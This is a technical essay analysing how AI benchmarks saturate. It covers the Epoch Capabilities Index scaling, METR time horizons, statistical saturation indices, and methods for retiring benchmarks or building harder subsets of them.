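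A benchmark's fame may also make its scores rise faster. ARC Prize offers prize money, companies put their ARC-AGI and HLE scores in launch announcements, and developers know which numbers journalists will quote. Scores on an equally hard but unknown test might have risen more slowly. Researchers could check this by keeping half of a new benchmark's topics secret for a year, then running old and new models on both halves. If the newer models gained much more on the publicized topics, attention was part of the cause.

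Writers who doubt AI progress also choose benchmarks selectively, by repeatedly citing whichever ones still have scores near zero. They and the enthusiasts can both quote accurate scores from the same month. A fairer record would choose the benchmarks in advance, such as every one released in a given quarter with a best score below 10%, and track them all for a fixed period, including those no longer discussed.

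## Placing benchmarks of different difficulty on one scale

Scores on different benchmarks are not in the same units. A rise from 2% to 5% on one test may take more progress than a rise from 40% to 60% on another. Models released years apart are also hard to compare, because a test that suits the older one is usually too easy for the newer one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) addressed both problems in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by fitting one statistical model to 38 benchmarks. Google DeepMind funded the work, and Epoch AI publishes an updated version of the results as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

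### One formula for every benchmark

The formula is the item response formula from the first section, applied to whole benchmarks instead of single items:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and the slope describes how quickly scores rise around that point. The slope is steep if all the items are about equally hard, because a model that can solve one can soon solve most of them, and shallow if the items range from easy to very hard.

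Epoch AI's *Methodology* includes two tests with the same difficulty, 145.4 index points, but different fitted slopes. ARC-AGI-1 has a slope of 0.21, so a model needs about 13 more index points to go from 20% to 80%. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, so the same rise takes about 35 points.

### How shared models join old and new tests

The formula is easier to work with in terms of odds, the score divided by one minus the score:

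ln(odds) = α(C − D)

Suppose one model scores 88% on an old test and 12% on a new one, and both tests have a slope of 1. The model is then 2 units above the old test's difficulty and 2 units below the new one's, so the new test is 4 units harder. If a later model takes only the new test and scores 50%, its ability equals that test's difficulty. That puts it 4 units above the old test's difficulty, so it would score about 98% there. The same method works when the slopes are unknown, but it needs more models that have taken both tests.

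Epoch AI has published scores showing such a chain across three mathematics tests: GSM8K (school word problems), OTIS Mock AIME (practice problems for a US contest) and the first three tiers of FrontierMath. The index values come from an earlier edition and differ slightly from current ones.

| Model | ECI | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 98.4 | 17% | – | – |
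| Llama 2-70B | 116.8 | 70% | – | – |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.7 | 92% | 1% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130.0 | – | 7% | 1% |
| o1-mini (high) | 136.8 | – | 47% | 1% |
| o3-mini (high) | 140.5 | – | 77% | 11% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 149.6 | – | 91% | 27% |

No model in these data was tested on both GSM8K and FrontierMath. The contest problems connect the two, because five models, including GPT-4, were tested on both GSM8K and the contest problems, and many later models were tested on both the contest problems and FrontierMath. The link to GSM8K is weak because those five models scored 82% to 92% on GSM8K and 1% to 7% on the contest problems, near the top of one test and the bottom of the other. The index addresses this by using dozens of other benchmarks, some of them of intermediate difficulty.

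The zero point and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, because adding a constant to every capability and difficulty doesn't change any predicted score. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande to 0 and its slope to 1. Epoch AI instead fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

### How well the formula fits

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They kept only models with scores on at least four benchmarks. They then used a standard least-squares program to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that brought predicted scores closest to the real ones, with a mild penalty on extreme values.

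The fit accounts for about 86% of the variance in scores, and its predictions are typically off by about 10 percentage points. That is respectable for a formula that gives each AI model a single number, but an error of that size is larger than the entire score on a newly released test.

The estimated pace of progress doesn't depend much on which benchmarks are included. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year on the paper's scale, and when Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random 100 times, 95% of the estimates fell between 0.43 and 0.64. They also checked whether companies had tuned their models to well-known tests. Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on benchmarks whose results the big companies publish than on those they don't, a gap equal to two to three months of progress. Splitting the benchmarks at random often produced a gap that large, so the result is weak evidence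 of tuning, but a modest amount is still possible.

Some of the prediction errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite. The ECI averages over these strengths and weaknesses, so two models with the same ECI can differ widely in the skill a new benchmark tests.

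### Why scores stay near zero for months

The formula also gives a rough idea of how long a low score should last. Epoch AI finds that the best models have gained about 14 index points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Dividing the required change in ln(odds) by the slope gives the number of index points, and dividing that by 14 gives the time in years. For a benchmark on which the best model starts at 2%:

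| Score | Slope of 0.21 (as on ARC-AGI-1) | Slope of 0.08 (as on WeirdML) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 months | 10 months |
| 10% | 7 months | 18 months |
| 20% | 10 months | 27 months |
| 50% | 16 months | 42 months |
| 90% | 25 months | 65 months |

Capability rises at a constant speed throughout this table, so the early flatness and later surge in scores both come from the shape of the curve. A low score is nearly equal to the odds of a correct answer, and those odds grow by a constant factor in each equal period. On the steeper test they double about every three months, so the score goes from 0.5% to 1%, then to 2%, then to 4%. On a test with 50 items, the first doubling adds only a quarter of an item, which is too small to notice.

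The FrontierMath score stayed at 1% between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini, while the index rose by nearly 7 points, about six months' progress at the recent pace. Over the next 4 points of the index, the score rose to 11%.

The time a benchmark takes to saturate depends as much on how fast models improve as on the benchmark's slope. The best models without extended reasoning gained only about 6 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025. At that rate, scores on the steeper test would take about three years to go from 2% to 50%, instead of 16 months, which helps to explain why scores on ARC-AGI-1 took so long to rise.

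Scores have sometimes risen much faster than the table implies. HLE took 15 to 19 months to go from 9% to 50%. If the index rises 14 points a year, that implies a slope of 0.10 to 0.13, well within the fitted range. ARC-AGI-3 went from 0.5% to 62.7% in under six months, which would imply a slope of nearly 1. Its score is based on squared efficiency rather than a count of solved items, so the formula may be the wrong one for it. Skill at this kind of game also probably improved faster than general capability, which the index can't represent.

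Ho and colleagues found that a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted the scores as well as the S-shaped curve did, which is another reason to treat the table as approximate. The two shapes are similar in the middle of the range but differ near 0%. If ARC-AGI-1 followed a straight line with the same distance between 20% and 80%, a score would go from 2% to 5% in under three weeks and reach 50% in nine months. So the data support the general picture of a slow start in the scores, but they don't show whether a benchmark at 2% will spend three weeks or four months below 5%.

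### What a low score says about capability

An item that a model solves 2% of the time yields about a thirteenth as much information as one it solves half the time, so a designer would need nearly 1,300 of the harder items to learn as much as from 100 of the easier ones.

On a 100-item test with ARC-AGI-1's fitted slope, a score of 50% gives a capability estimate with a standard error of about 1 index point. At a score of 2%, the standard error is 3.4 points, or nearly three months of progress. With WeirdML's slope, the standard errors are 2.5 and 9 points. These figures include only the error from which items happen to be on the test. Specialised skills and differences between harnesses add more error.

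The forum post *A benchmark is a sensor* makes a similar calculation from the scatter in real scores. It estimates an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75 for a model that scores 50% on FrontierMath Tier 4, and 176 ± 4 for one that scores 95%. The post assumes that the scatter is the same at every score, but describes this as a poor assumption near 0% and 100%, where scores vary less. The ±4 is therefore probably too large, but the error still grows considerably between 50% and 95%.

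Those two estimates imply a slope of about 0.20 for Tier 4. With that slope and a gain of 14 points a year, the rise from 5% to 97.6% should have taken more than two years, but it took 14 months. Epoch AI's correction of the problems explains some of the difference, and mathematics may have improved faster than other skills. The early scores may also have given a misleading slope.

### Where the model strains

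A few scores near zero are very weak evidence of how hard a benchmark is. Suppose a model with an ECI of 150 gets 1% on a new test. If the slope is 0.21, the test's difficulty is about 172, and the best models should pass 50% in 19 months. If the slope is 0.08, the difficulty is about 207, and they should pass 50% in four years. A model 5 points stronger would have an expected score of 2.8% in the first case and 1.5% in the second, a difference too small to detect on a test of 100 items.

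Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high, because nearly all the scores lie on the flat part of the curve. A forecaster who relied on these estimates would expect the benchmarks to take longer to saturate than they will.

Epoch AI's current method partly addresses this problem. Epoch AI switched the index to a Bayesian model on 4 November 2026, according to its *Our latest work*. The Bayesian model produces a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope. The index now includes an AI model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. That rule excludes AI models whose scores are all near the floor or ceiling, but it doesn't exclude a benchmark on which every model scores close to zero.

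The 90% intervals are wide for the newest models. Claude Opus 5 scores 161.6, with an interval from 158.9 to 164.7, and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 161.1, with an interval from 158.7 to 164.4. These intervals overlap almost completely, so the index can't rank the two models. The interval for OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, is only about half as wide. This is partly because o3 scores close to GPT-5, where Epoch AI fixes the scale, and probably also because more benchmarks were still in their useful range for o3.

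Screening causes a different kind of error. In the formula, a score depends only on capability, difficulty and slope, but a screening model also loses points because the designer selected questions it had failed. In the earlier example of two equally good models, the screening model scored 25% and the other 35%. With a slope of 0.21, that gap converts to 2.3 index points, or about two months of progress. With a slope of 0.08, it converts to 6 points, or five months. A model's other scores reduce the error, but not by much if it has only four.

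This probably did little harm to the original fit. The fit includes WinoGrande, HellaSwag and Adversarial NLI, but the models used to screen them date from 2019 or earlier, and the main analysis covers only 2023 onwards. The paper's list of benchmarks does not include HLE, whose screening models are in the data. Anyone who adds HLE should leave out the scores of GPT-4o, o1 and the other models used to screen it.

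Errors in answer keys also distort the curve, because the formula allows scores to approach 100%. If these errors cap scores at 75%, a perfect model appears to be only about 5 points above the benchmark's difficulty (at a slope of 0.21), however capable it really is.

Working with single items instead of benchmark averages would help with some of these problems, but few designers publish the necessary data. A Stanford lab has compiled item-by-item results from 19 AI systems on 1,792 of the questions that Phan and colleagues collected for HLE, with 39% of the possible results filled in. On some questions, no system that tried scored a correct answer. The best-fitting difficulty for such a question is infinite, whether the question is slightly too hard, far too hard or has a wrong answer key. In the same dataset, one version of DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 24% and another scores exactly zero, which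 looks more like a data error than a difference in ability.

### METR's time horizon

METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, avoids part of the problem of comparing difficulty by measuring how long tasks take people. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), its researchers timed experts on software tasks and then ran AI models on the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long experts take on tasks that the model is expected to complete half the time. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the best models' horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

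Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the procedure. Each model attempts each task about eight times. A logistic regression, the same S-shaped curve as before, then relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the time a person needs:

ln(odds of success) = β(ln h − ln t)

Here t is how long the task takes a human, h is the model's horizon and β is how sharply success falls with task length. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. If β is 1, for example, doubling the task length halves the odds of success. A model with a one-hour horizon would then complete 80% of 15-minute tasks, 33% of two-hour tasks and 11% of eight-hour tasks. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which in this example would be 15 minutes.

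Here ln h takes the place of capability in the ECI formula and ln t takes the place of difficulty, but the difficulty is now a measured time. A task that no model can solve therefore still has a known position on the scale, whereas in the ECI its difficulty would be a guess. The tasks also vary widely in length, so weak and strong models each have some tasks they solve about half the time, and scores on such a test need not stay near zero for the first year.

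Using task length as the common scale assumes that longer tasks are harder for models. This holds well enough on METR's software tasks to give a usable curve, but it isn't true in general. The Center for AI Safety found that models were no less successful on the longer freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

The two scales agree fairly well where they overlap. Ho and colleagues found that estimated capability accounts for 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, it estimated that a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months. The same progress therefore appears as a straight line on a chart of the ECI and as an exponential on a chart of time horizons.

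Both also show faster progress from 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the ECI to April of that year and a 40% acceleration in METR's horizons to October. The exact date and size deserve some caution. When Ho and colleagues tested their detection method on synthetic data with no acceleration, it still detected acceleration 38% of the time on average.

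### The top of METR's scale

Even a wide range of tasks has a maximum difficulty. METR revised its collection in early 2026 as Time Horizon 1.1, adding longer tasks and removing some flawed ones, according to the forum post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*. Using the new set, the post estimates that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with roughly threefold before 2024. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still used that version in August 2026.

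By then the best models had exceeded the range it could measure reliably. In May, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and called any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. The Decoder reported that only 5 of the 228 tasks would take a person that long.

Five tasks are too few for a precise estimate. With β equal to 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon would solve half of all 16-hour tasks, and one with a 32-hour horizon would solve two thirds. On average, they would solve 2.5 and 3.3 of five such tasks, a difference smaller than the standard error from the choice of tasks. Running each task eight times hardly helps, because the uncertainty comes from having so few tasks. The shorter tasks don't help much either, since both models solve nearly all of them.

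Any test loses information in this way near its ceiling, but METR can extend its scale without discarding old results because it places new tasks according to how long people need for them. Timing three experts on a single 40-hour task takes 120 hours of paid, skilled work, and METR would need more than a few such tasks.

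## Deciding that a benchmark is saturated and replacing it

In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond from its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several benchmarks, because the test was saturated. The decision seems justified. GPT-6 Astra scores 96.3%, well above the 65% that experts scored on the wider GPQA collection, and with only 198 questions, a gap of a few points between two leading models could easily be due to chance. These are separate reasons, because models can match people on a benchmark, or pass some high score, and still differ measurably from one another. They can also become impossible to tell apart long before they reach either point.

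### Matching people

*Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* (2024) describes saturation as the point at which the best models match human performance within the margin of error. Kiela and colleagues also used people as the reference in 2021, when they charted the history of well-known benchmarks. *The Evolving Landscape of LLM Evaluation* explains that the chart puts each benchmark's first score at −1 and the human score at 0, which amounts to

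rescaled score = (model − human) / (human − first score)

On a scale where a benchmark's first score is −1 and the human score is 0, BERT's 86% on SWAG is −0.07, since the first score was 59% and people scored 88%. By this measure, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Switchboard (recorded telephone calls) took more than 20 years to saturate, while the language tests GLUE and SQuAD 2.0 took one or two.

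The rescaling makes very different tests comparable, but it hides each one's initial score. A benchmark that began at 2% because its designers screened out easier questions starts at the same point on the chart as one that began at 60%.

Whether a benchmark counts as saturated by the human criterion also depends on which people take the test. Measured against skilled non-experts, GPQA Diamond was saturated from the start, because GPT-4 already did better than they had on the wider GPQA collection. Humanity's Last Exam has no human score. Akhtar and colleagues reject the human criterion partly because baselines are often missing or inconsistent. Comparing models with people is useful for other purposes, but it is an unreliable way to tell when a benchmark is saturated.

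### Passing a fixed score

Saturation can also be defined by a fixed score, which requires no human baseline. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2026) surveyed 52 reasoning benchmarks used for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, and counted a benchmark as saturated once a model from any of the three companies reached 80%. By that definition, 27 were saturated. Benchmarks for common sense, mathematics, general knowledge and reading were the most likely to be saturated, and those for programming and tool use were the least likely.

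Of the 25 benchmarks still below 80%, 15 came out in 2025, eight came out in 2024, and two are older tests that combine text with images or video. Ten of the 25 therefore date from before 2025, so models had passed at most 27 of the 37 benchmarks from that period, or 73%. Deveci and Ataman overstate this when they say that models have passed nearly all the benchmarks released before 2025, though the claim does hold for those released before 2024. Recent benchmarks have also had less time to reach 80%, so the pattern can't show whether newer tests will last longer.

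The 80% threshold is convenient but arbitrary. If a quarter of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong, a perfect model would score below 80%, and the survey would always list the test as unsolved. On a two-option test, a model can score about 80% by knowing only 60% of the answers and guessing the rest. A large benchmark can also reliably distinguish a model that scores 82% from one that scores 90%, so retiring it at 80% would discard a useful test.

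Deveci and Ataman also found that companies often stop reporting scores on a benchmark once their models do well on it. Surveys of published scores are therefore incomplete, because they may lack the later scores that would show whether strong models still differ.

### Losing the power to separate models

Ott and colleagues studied saturation across many benchmarks in 2022. According to Akhtar and colleagues, that work showed that saturation was common but gave no numerical test for it. Akhtar and colleagues provide one, based on the gap between the scores of the best and fifth-best models. They chose the fifth-best model because most leaderboards cover only five to seven recent, strong models.

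Let s₁ and s₅ be the two scores as fractions, and n the number of items. The index S is

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n )

S = e^(−R²)

R is the gap divided by a standard error. If the gap is small compared with that error, R is near 0 and S is near 1. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark highly saturated if S is at least 0.7, and very highly saturated if S is at least 0.9.

The formula uses √n where the ordinary one would use n, so a test with 2,500 items counts as if it had 50. This is because the benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the full count would give the largest ones tiny standard errors and so very low values of S.

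On a 2,500-item benchmark where the best model scores 90% and the fifth 88%, the standard error in the formula is 6.3 points, R is 0.32 and S is 0.90. On a new benchmark of the same size where those scores are 2% and 1%, the standard error is 2.4 points, R is 0.41 and S is 0.84. The index classes both as highly saturated, although the best model still fails 98% of the new benchmark.

Akhtar and colleagues know this and call the second case stagnation. But their index, S, doesn't measure the distance to the ceiling, because they use the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, and the best model always reaches its own score. Anyone who computes S therefore has to check the scores separately to see which end of the scale they are on. In their conference slides, they give ARC-AGI-1 as an example of how a new kind of model can end stagnation.

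### How much depends on the square root

With the ordinary standard error, S falls to 0.006 in the first example and 0.0002 in the second, and both benchmarks move into the lowest category. Akhtar and colleagues tested the choice of standard error on their whole sample. The order of the benchmarks stayed similar (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% kept the same category, so the number that count as saturated depends on which standard error is used.

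Neither version corresponds to a standard significance test. Two models that a tester picked in advance differ significantly at the 5% level if the gap between their scores is more than 1.96 standard errors. But the best and fifth-best of five models are picked for having the highest and lowest scores, which makes a large gap more likely. If all five were equally good, with independent errors, the gap would exceed 1.96 standard errors about 29% of the time. A threshold of about 2.7 standard errors reduces this to 5%.

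On that basis, the gap between 90% and 88% (2.3 ordinary standard errors) is a little too small to count, and the gap between 2% and 1% (2.9 ordinary standard errors) is just large enough. The comparison is rough, especially near zero, but it puts both benchmarks close to the borderline, which neither version of the index does.

The mismatch grows with the size of the test:

| Items | Largest gap that still counts as highly saturated, in ordinary standard errors |
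|---|---|
| 100 | 1.9 |
| 500 | 2.8 |
| 2,500 | 4.2 |
| 10,000 | 6.0 |

The index therefore agrees with the usual test at around 450 items. On much larger benchmarks, it can indicate high saturation even when the models clearly differ.

Five benchmarks from the paper's case studies show the practical effect. The last column converts the published figures to ordinary standard errors:

| Benchmark | Items | Gap in points | S | Gap in ordinary standard errors |
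|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 1.4 |
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | 2.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | 4.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | 8.7 |

MATH-500, a set of competition problems, is saturated by any definition, since its top five models score between 98.2% and 99.2%. LiveBench, a regularly updated test, has the highest index of the five, but its best models score only about 79%, so it would count as unsolved under the 80% rule. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that scores have stagnated, which is probably right unless errors in the answer keys prevent models from scoring much above 80%. Only an audit of the keys could rule that out.

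TruthfulQA and Humanity's Last Exam separate their top models well. The paper says so too, but its own rule counts models as statistically similar if R is below 1.96, and R is 0.78 for TruthfulQA and 1.23 for Humanity's Last Exam. S is useful for ranking benchmarks and deciding which to examine first. An item-by-item comparison of the leading models is better for a decision about a single benchmark.

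### What 60 benchmarks show about lasting longer

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text benchmarks. They started with the 190 benchmarks mentioned in 61 reports that major AI companies published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept the text benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had usable leaderboards, then added some to cover missing types. Of the 60, 29 were highly saturated, including 14 in the top category. A benchmark counts as highly saturated when its leading models score close together, whether those scores are high or low.

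The paper's abstract states that saturation increases with age. Of the benchmarks up to two years old, 42.9% were highly saturated, compared with 54.5% of those over five years old, but the difference isn't statistically significant. If the three age groups are about the same size, the standard error of the difference is around 16 points, so the comparison could miss even a substantial effect of age.

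In a regression on many benchmark properties, age and the number of items have the most consistent effects. The regression explains 88% of the variation, but it uses many predictors, and the figure comes from the same 60 benchmarks used to fit it. Age may also stand in for other differences, such as older tests being aimed at much weaker models. The researchers suggest that repeated work on a fixed target brings models' scores together, but acknowledge that their analysis can't establish the cause.

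The effect of size is partly built into the formula. With scores of 90% and 88%, S is 0.98 on 100 items, 0.90 on 2,500 and 0.52 on 100,000. Larger benchmarks would therefore look less saturated even if their leading models were no further apart. The advice to use more items is still sound, because more items reduce the error.

The sample has too few private benchmarks to settle the most surprising claim, that private test sets don't help. It includes 56 public benchmarks and four private ones. If private benchmarks saturated at the overall rate of 48%, all four would still escape saturation about 7% of the time by luck, so even a perfect record for the private tests wouldn't have been significant in a comparison of rates. The data are compatible with no benefit from privacy and with a large one. The classification is also uncertain, because another copy of the paper by Akhtar and colleagues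 counts 52 public and eight private benchmarks, though it reaches the same conclusion.

Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 and the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games rose quickly even though few or none of the items were public. Keeping items private makes the answers harder to memorize, but a model that learns to do the task will still solve them. Designers should use a private set to make scores more reliable, but they shouldn't count on it to make the benchmark last.

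The evidence on other design choices is no stronger. Multilingual benchmarks were less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Benchmarks with open-ended answers were no less saturated than multiple-choice ones. Frequently cited benchmarks were more saturated, but the difference was not significant after adjusting for age.

Questions written by experts seemed to last longer than crowdsourced ones of similar age. Akhtar and colleagues name ARC-AGI among the benchmarks that had not saturated, but models reached 98% on its first version in early 2026. If a benchmark has gone years without saturating, its scores may simply not have started to rise yet.

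### A rule for retirement

Akhtar and colleagues recommend that designers write the procedure for revising or retiring a benchmark before they release it. Writing it early matters because, once a test is well known, its organizers benefit from keeping it in use, and companies benefit from retiring whichever tests their rivals lead.

Such a rule needs an estimate of the ceiling as well as a test of separation. A workable version would be:

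1. Audit a random sample of answer keys to estimate the highest score that a perfect solver could reach.
2. Run at least five leading models on the same harness, and compare them item by item.
3. If the gap between the first and the fifth is below about 2.7 standard errors and the best score is within the margin of error of the ceiling, stop using the benchmark to rank leading models.
4. If the gap is that small but the scores are far below the ceiling, keep the benchmark. Check the harness and the keys, and consider adding items.

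The designer should also state the smallest difference the benchmark is supposed to detect. When scores are near 90%, a benchmark with 198 questions can reliably detect a difference of about 6 points between two models. Detecting a 2-point difference takes about 1,700 questions, or fewer if the models are compared question by question. A small benchmark can therefore seem saturated when it only needs more questions of the same difficulty.

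Some benchmarks should be retired before they stop separating models. OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified because of faulty tests and memorized fixes, and no measure of separation would have revealed either problem. Other benchmarks no longer rank the leading models but can still rank small ones. On the full MMLU test, the *SMART Filtering* paper reports 66.4% for the small model Llama 3 8B and 51.7% for Gemma 7B, another small model. Developers of small models have no reason to abandon a test that leaves so much room for improvement. Retired benchmarks are also worth running occasionally on new models, to check that they haven't lost an old ability.

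### New tests and refreshed items

Artificial Analysis replaced several of the tests in its index with new ones in version 4.0. It dropped AIME 2025 (a mathematics contest), LiveCodeBench and MMLU-Pro. It added a test of models' knowledge and their tendency to invent answers, a set of practical tasks from 44 professions, and CritPt, a set of research problems in physics. The Decoder reports that the top score fell from 73 to 50. The drop came from the change of tests, so a chart that joined the two versions would wrongly suggest that models had become worse.

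The new tests lowered scores more than they separated the leading models, which scored 50 (GPT-5.2), 49 (Claude Opus 4.5) and 48 (Gemini 3 Pro Preview). In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced two more tests with harder versions meant to separate the leading models better, and it removed GPQA Diamond less than three months later. Keeping a continuous record across such changes requires running some of the same models on both versions, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does on a larger scale.

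Continual refresh replaces a benchmark's questions but keeps its name and format. This protects against memorization, because a model can't have trained on questions that didn't exist yet. But it doesn't make the test harder unless the designer asks for harder questions. A model that has learned to solve one kind of question will go on solving new ones like it. LiveBench is regularly refreshed and still had the least separation of the five case studies.

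In Dynabench, people write new items to defeat the latest model. This raises the difficulty, but each round also selects for items that model fails, so scores fall partly because of the selection. A designer using this method could keep a random fifth of the old items in each edition. If a model's score on those items stays the same while its total falls by 20 points, the new items are harder and the model hasn't changed.

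Another option is to keep the tasks and change the scoring. Version 5.0.1 of Artificial Analysis's index does this for AA-Briefcase, a set of office projects. The best model had met every criterion in only 3% of the tasks. Judges now compare two models' work on the same task and choose the better analysis and the better presentation. These choices are combined with how often each model meets the criteria to produce an Elo rating, the system used to rank chess players. The rating has no fixed ceiling, because a model can keep gaining points as long as judges can tell better work from worse.

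The index converts the rating to a score with (Elo − 500)/2,000, then raises anything below 0 to 0 and lowers anything above 1 to 1. A model rated 1,000 therefore contributes 0.25, and every model rated above 2,500 contributes 1. Artificial Analysis says it may change these reference values as models improve. That would keep the scores of stronger models distinct, but scores from before and after the change could not be compared directly.

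### When a harder subset restarts the low scores

The easiest way to replace a saturated benchmark is to use a subset of its existing items. Version 5.0.1 of the index includes two such subsets, each making up 10% of the index. HLE-Diamond has 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge, and the CritPt v2 hard subset has 40 of that test's 70 problems.

A subset's first scores depend on how the designer chooses its items. Keeping the items that current models fail is adversarial selection, which lowers the first scores. Choosing items by how people did on them doesn't automatically lower the scores. GPQA Diamond's items were chosen this way, and GPT-4 started well above chance on it.

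HLE-Diamond, a subset of HLE, also started well above zero. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 80.2% on it, which is already close to the ceiling and about 25 points above the best score on the main HLE leaderboard. Better answer keys and easier questions could each account for part of that difference. If scores on the subset rise as steeply as those on the full exam did, and models keep gaining 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, the best model would go from 80% to 95% in about a year.

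If "hard" in the CritPt subset means that models failed the problems, a low first score is partly a product of that selection. The score is easier to interpret if physicists judged the difficulty. Either way, 40 problems is a small sample. A model that scores 20% has a standard error of about 6 points from the choice of problems, and the five attempts that Artificial Analysis makes at each problem only partly reduce it.

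Choosing failures is especially risky when a benchmark is nearly saturated, because wrong answer keys make up more and more of what is left. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, 40 of them with wrong keys, and the best model never happens to match a wrong key. The designer keeps only the items that this model fails:

| Model's score on the full test | Items kept | Share with wrong keys | Ceiling of the subset |
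|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 300 | 13% | 87% |
| 80% | 200 | 20% | 80% |
| 90% | 100 | 40% | 60% |
| 95% | 50 | 80% | 20% |

When models score 95%, only ten of the 50 questions they still fail are sound. A benchmark built from those 50 would start near zero and never rise above 20%, however good the models became. A designer who wants to reuse failed questions should select them early, while many of the failures are still on sound questions, and have experts check the answer key for each question kept.

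### Dropping only what every model solves

SMART filtering (Selection Methodology for Accurate, Reduced and Targeted filtering) begins with the opposite kind of item. *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* describes how researchers ran seven strong open models on three multiple-choice tests: MMLU, CommonsenseQA and ARC, a set of science questions that has nothing to do with ARC-AGI. After removing exact duplicates and a few unsuitable sections, they applied three filters:

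- Easy items: all seven models choose the right answer with more than 80% confidence. The researchers kept a random tenth of these, so that a later model that fails them would still lose points.
- Items that models may have seen in training: all seven models choose the right answer with the same confidence when they see only the answer options and not the question.
- Near-duplicates: the text of two or more questions is so similar that they measure almost the same thing. The researchers removed half of each such group at random.

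Easy items were by far the largest category, and the scores afterwards were lower but nowhere near zero:

| Test | Items before | Items after | Best score before | Best score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 3,530 | 1,097 | 93.9% | 83.0% |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 8,000 | 84.1% | 74.3% |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 802 | 88.5% | 84.5% |

The order of the 11 models hardly changed, partly because six of them were used in the filtering and had all solved every easy item that it removed. Removing those items took the same number of right answers from each of the six, which can't change their order relative to one another. Screening on failures can change the order, because each model loses a different number of right answers.

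The gaps between scores grew, but that doesn't mean the shorter tests separate models better. Suppose two models each solve the same 30 easy problems on a 70-problem test. On the other 40, one solves 16 and the other solves eight of those 16. Their scores are 66% and 54% on the full test, and 40% and 20% on the harder 40. Removing the easy problems widens the gap from 11 to 20 points, but the models still differ on the same eight problems, so a sign test gives the same result. If these were the first and fifth models on a leaderboard, the saturation index would still fall from 0.79 to 0.53.

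The published ARC scores support this. The gap between the two best models rose from 0.5 to 1.1 points but fell from 0.9 to 0.7 standard errors, because the filtered test is much shorter. SMART filtering therefore didn't make those two models easier to tell apart. It did preserve nearly the same ranking with less than a third of the questions, which saves most of the cost of testing. Rankings on the filtered tests also agreed better with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers. Removing contaminated or repetitive items may have helped.

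SMART filtering also raises the share of wrong answer keys, since seven models will seldom all agree confidently on a wrong key. If 2% of the ARC keys were wrong and nearly all of those items survived, the share would rise to about 6%. The problem would be much worse in a subset made only of questions the models failed, where the same items could make up most of the test.

If the filter removes 2,400 questions that every strong model solves, the designer could spend the money saved on new questions on which those models disagree, so that the benchmark separates them better. The best questions for this are ones that leading models solve about half the time. To find them, the designer has to run the models several times on new material and keep some of the questions they solve as well as some they fail.
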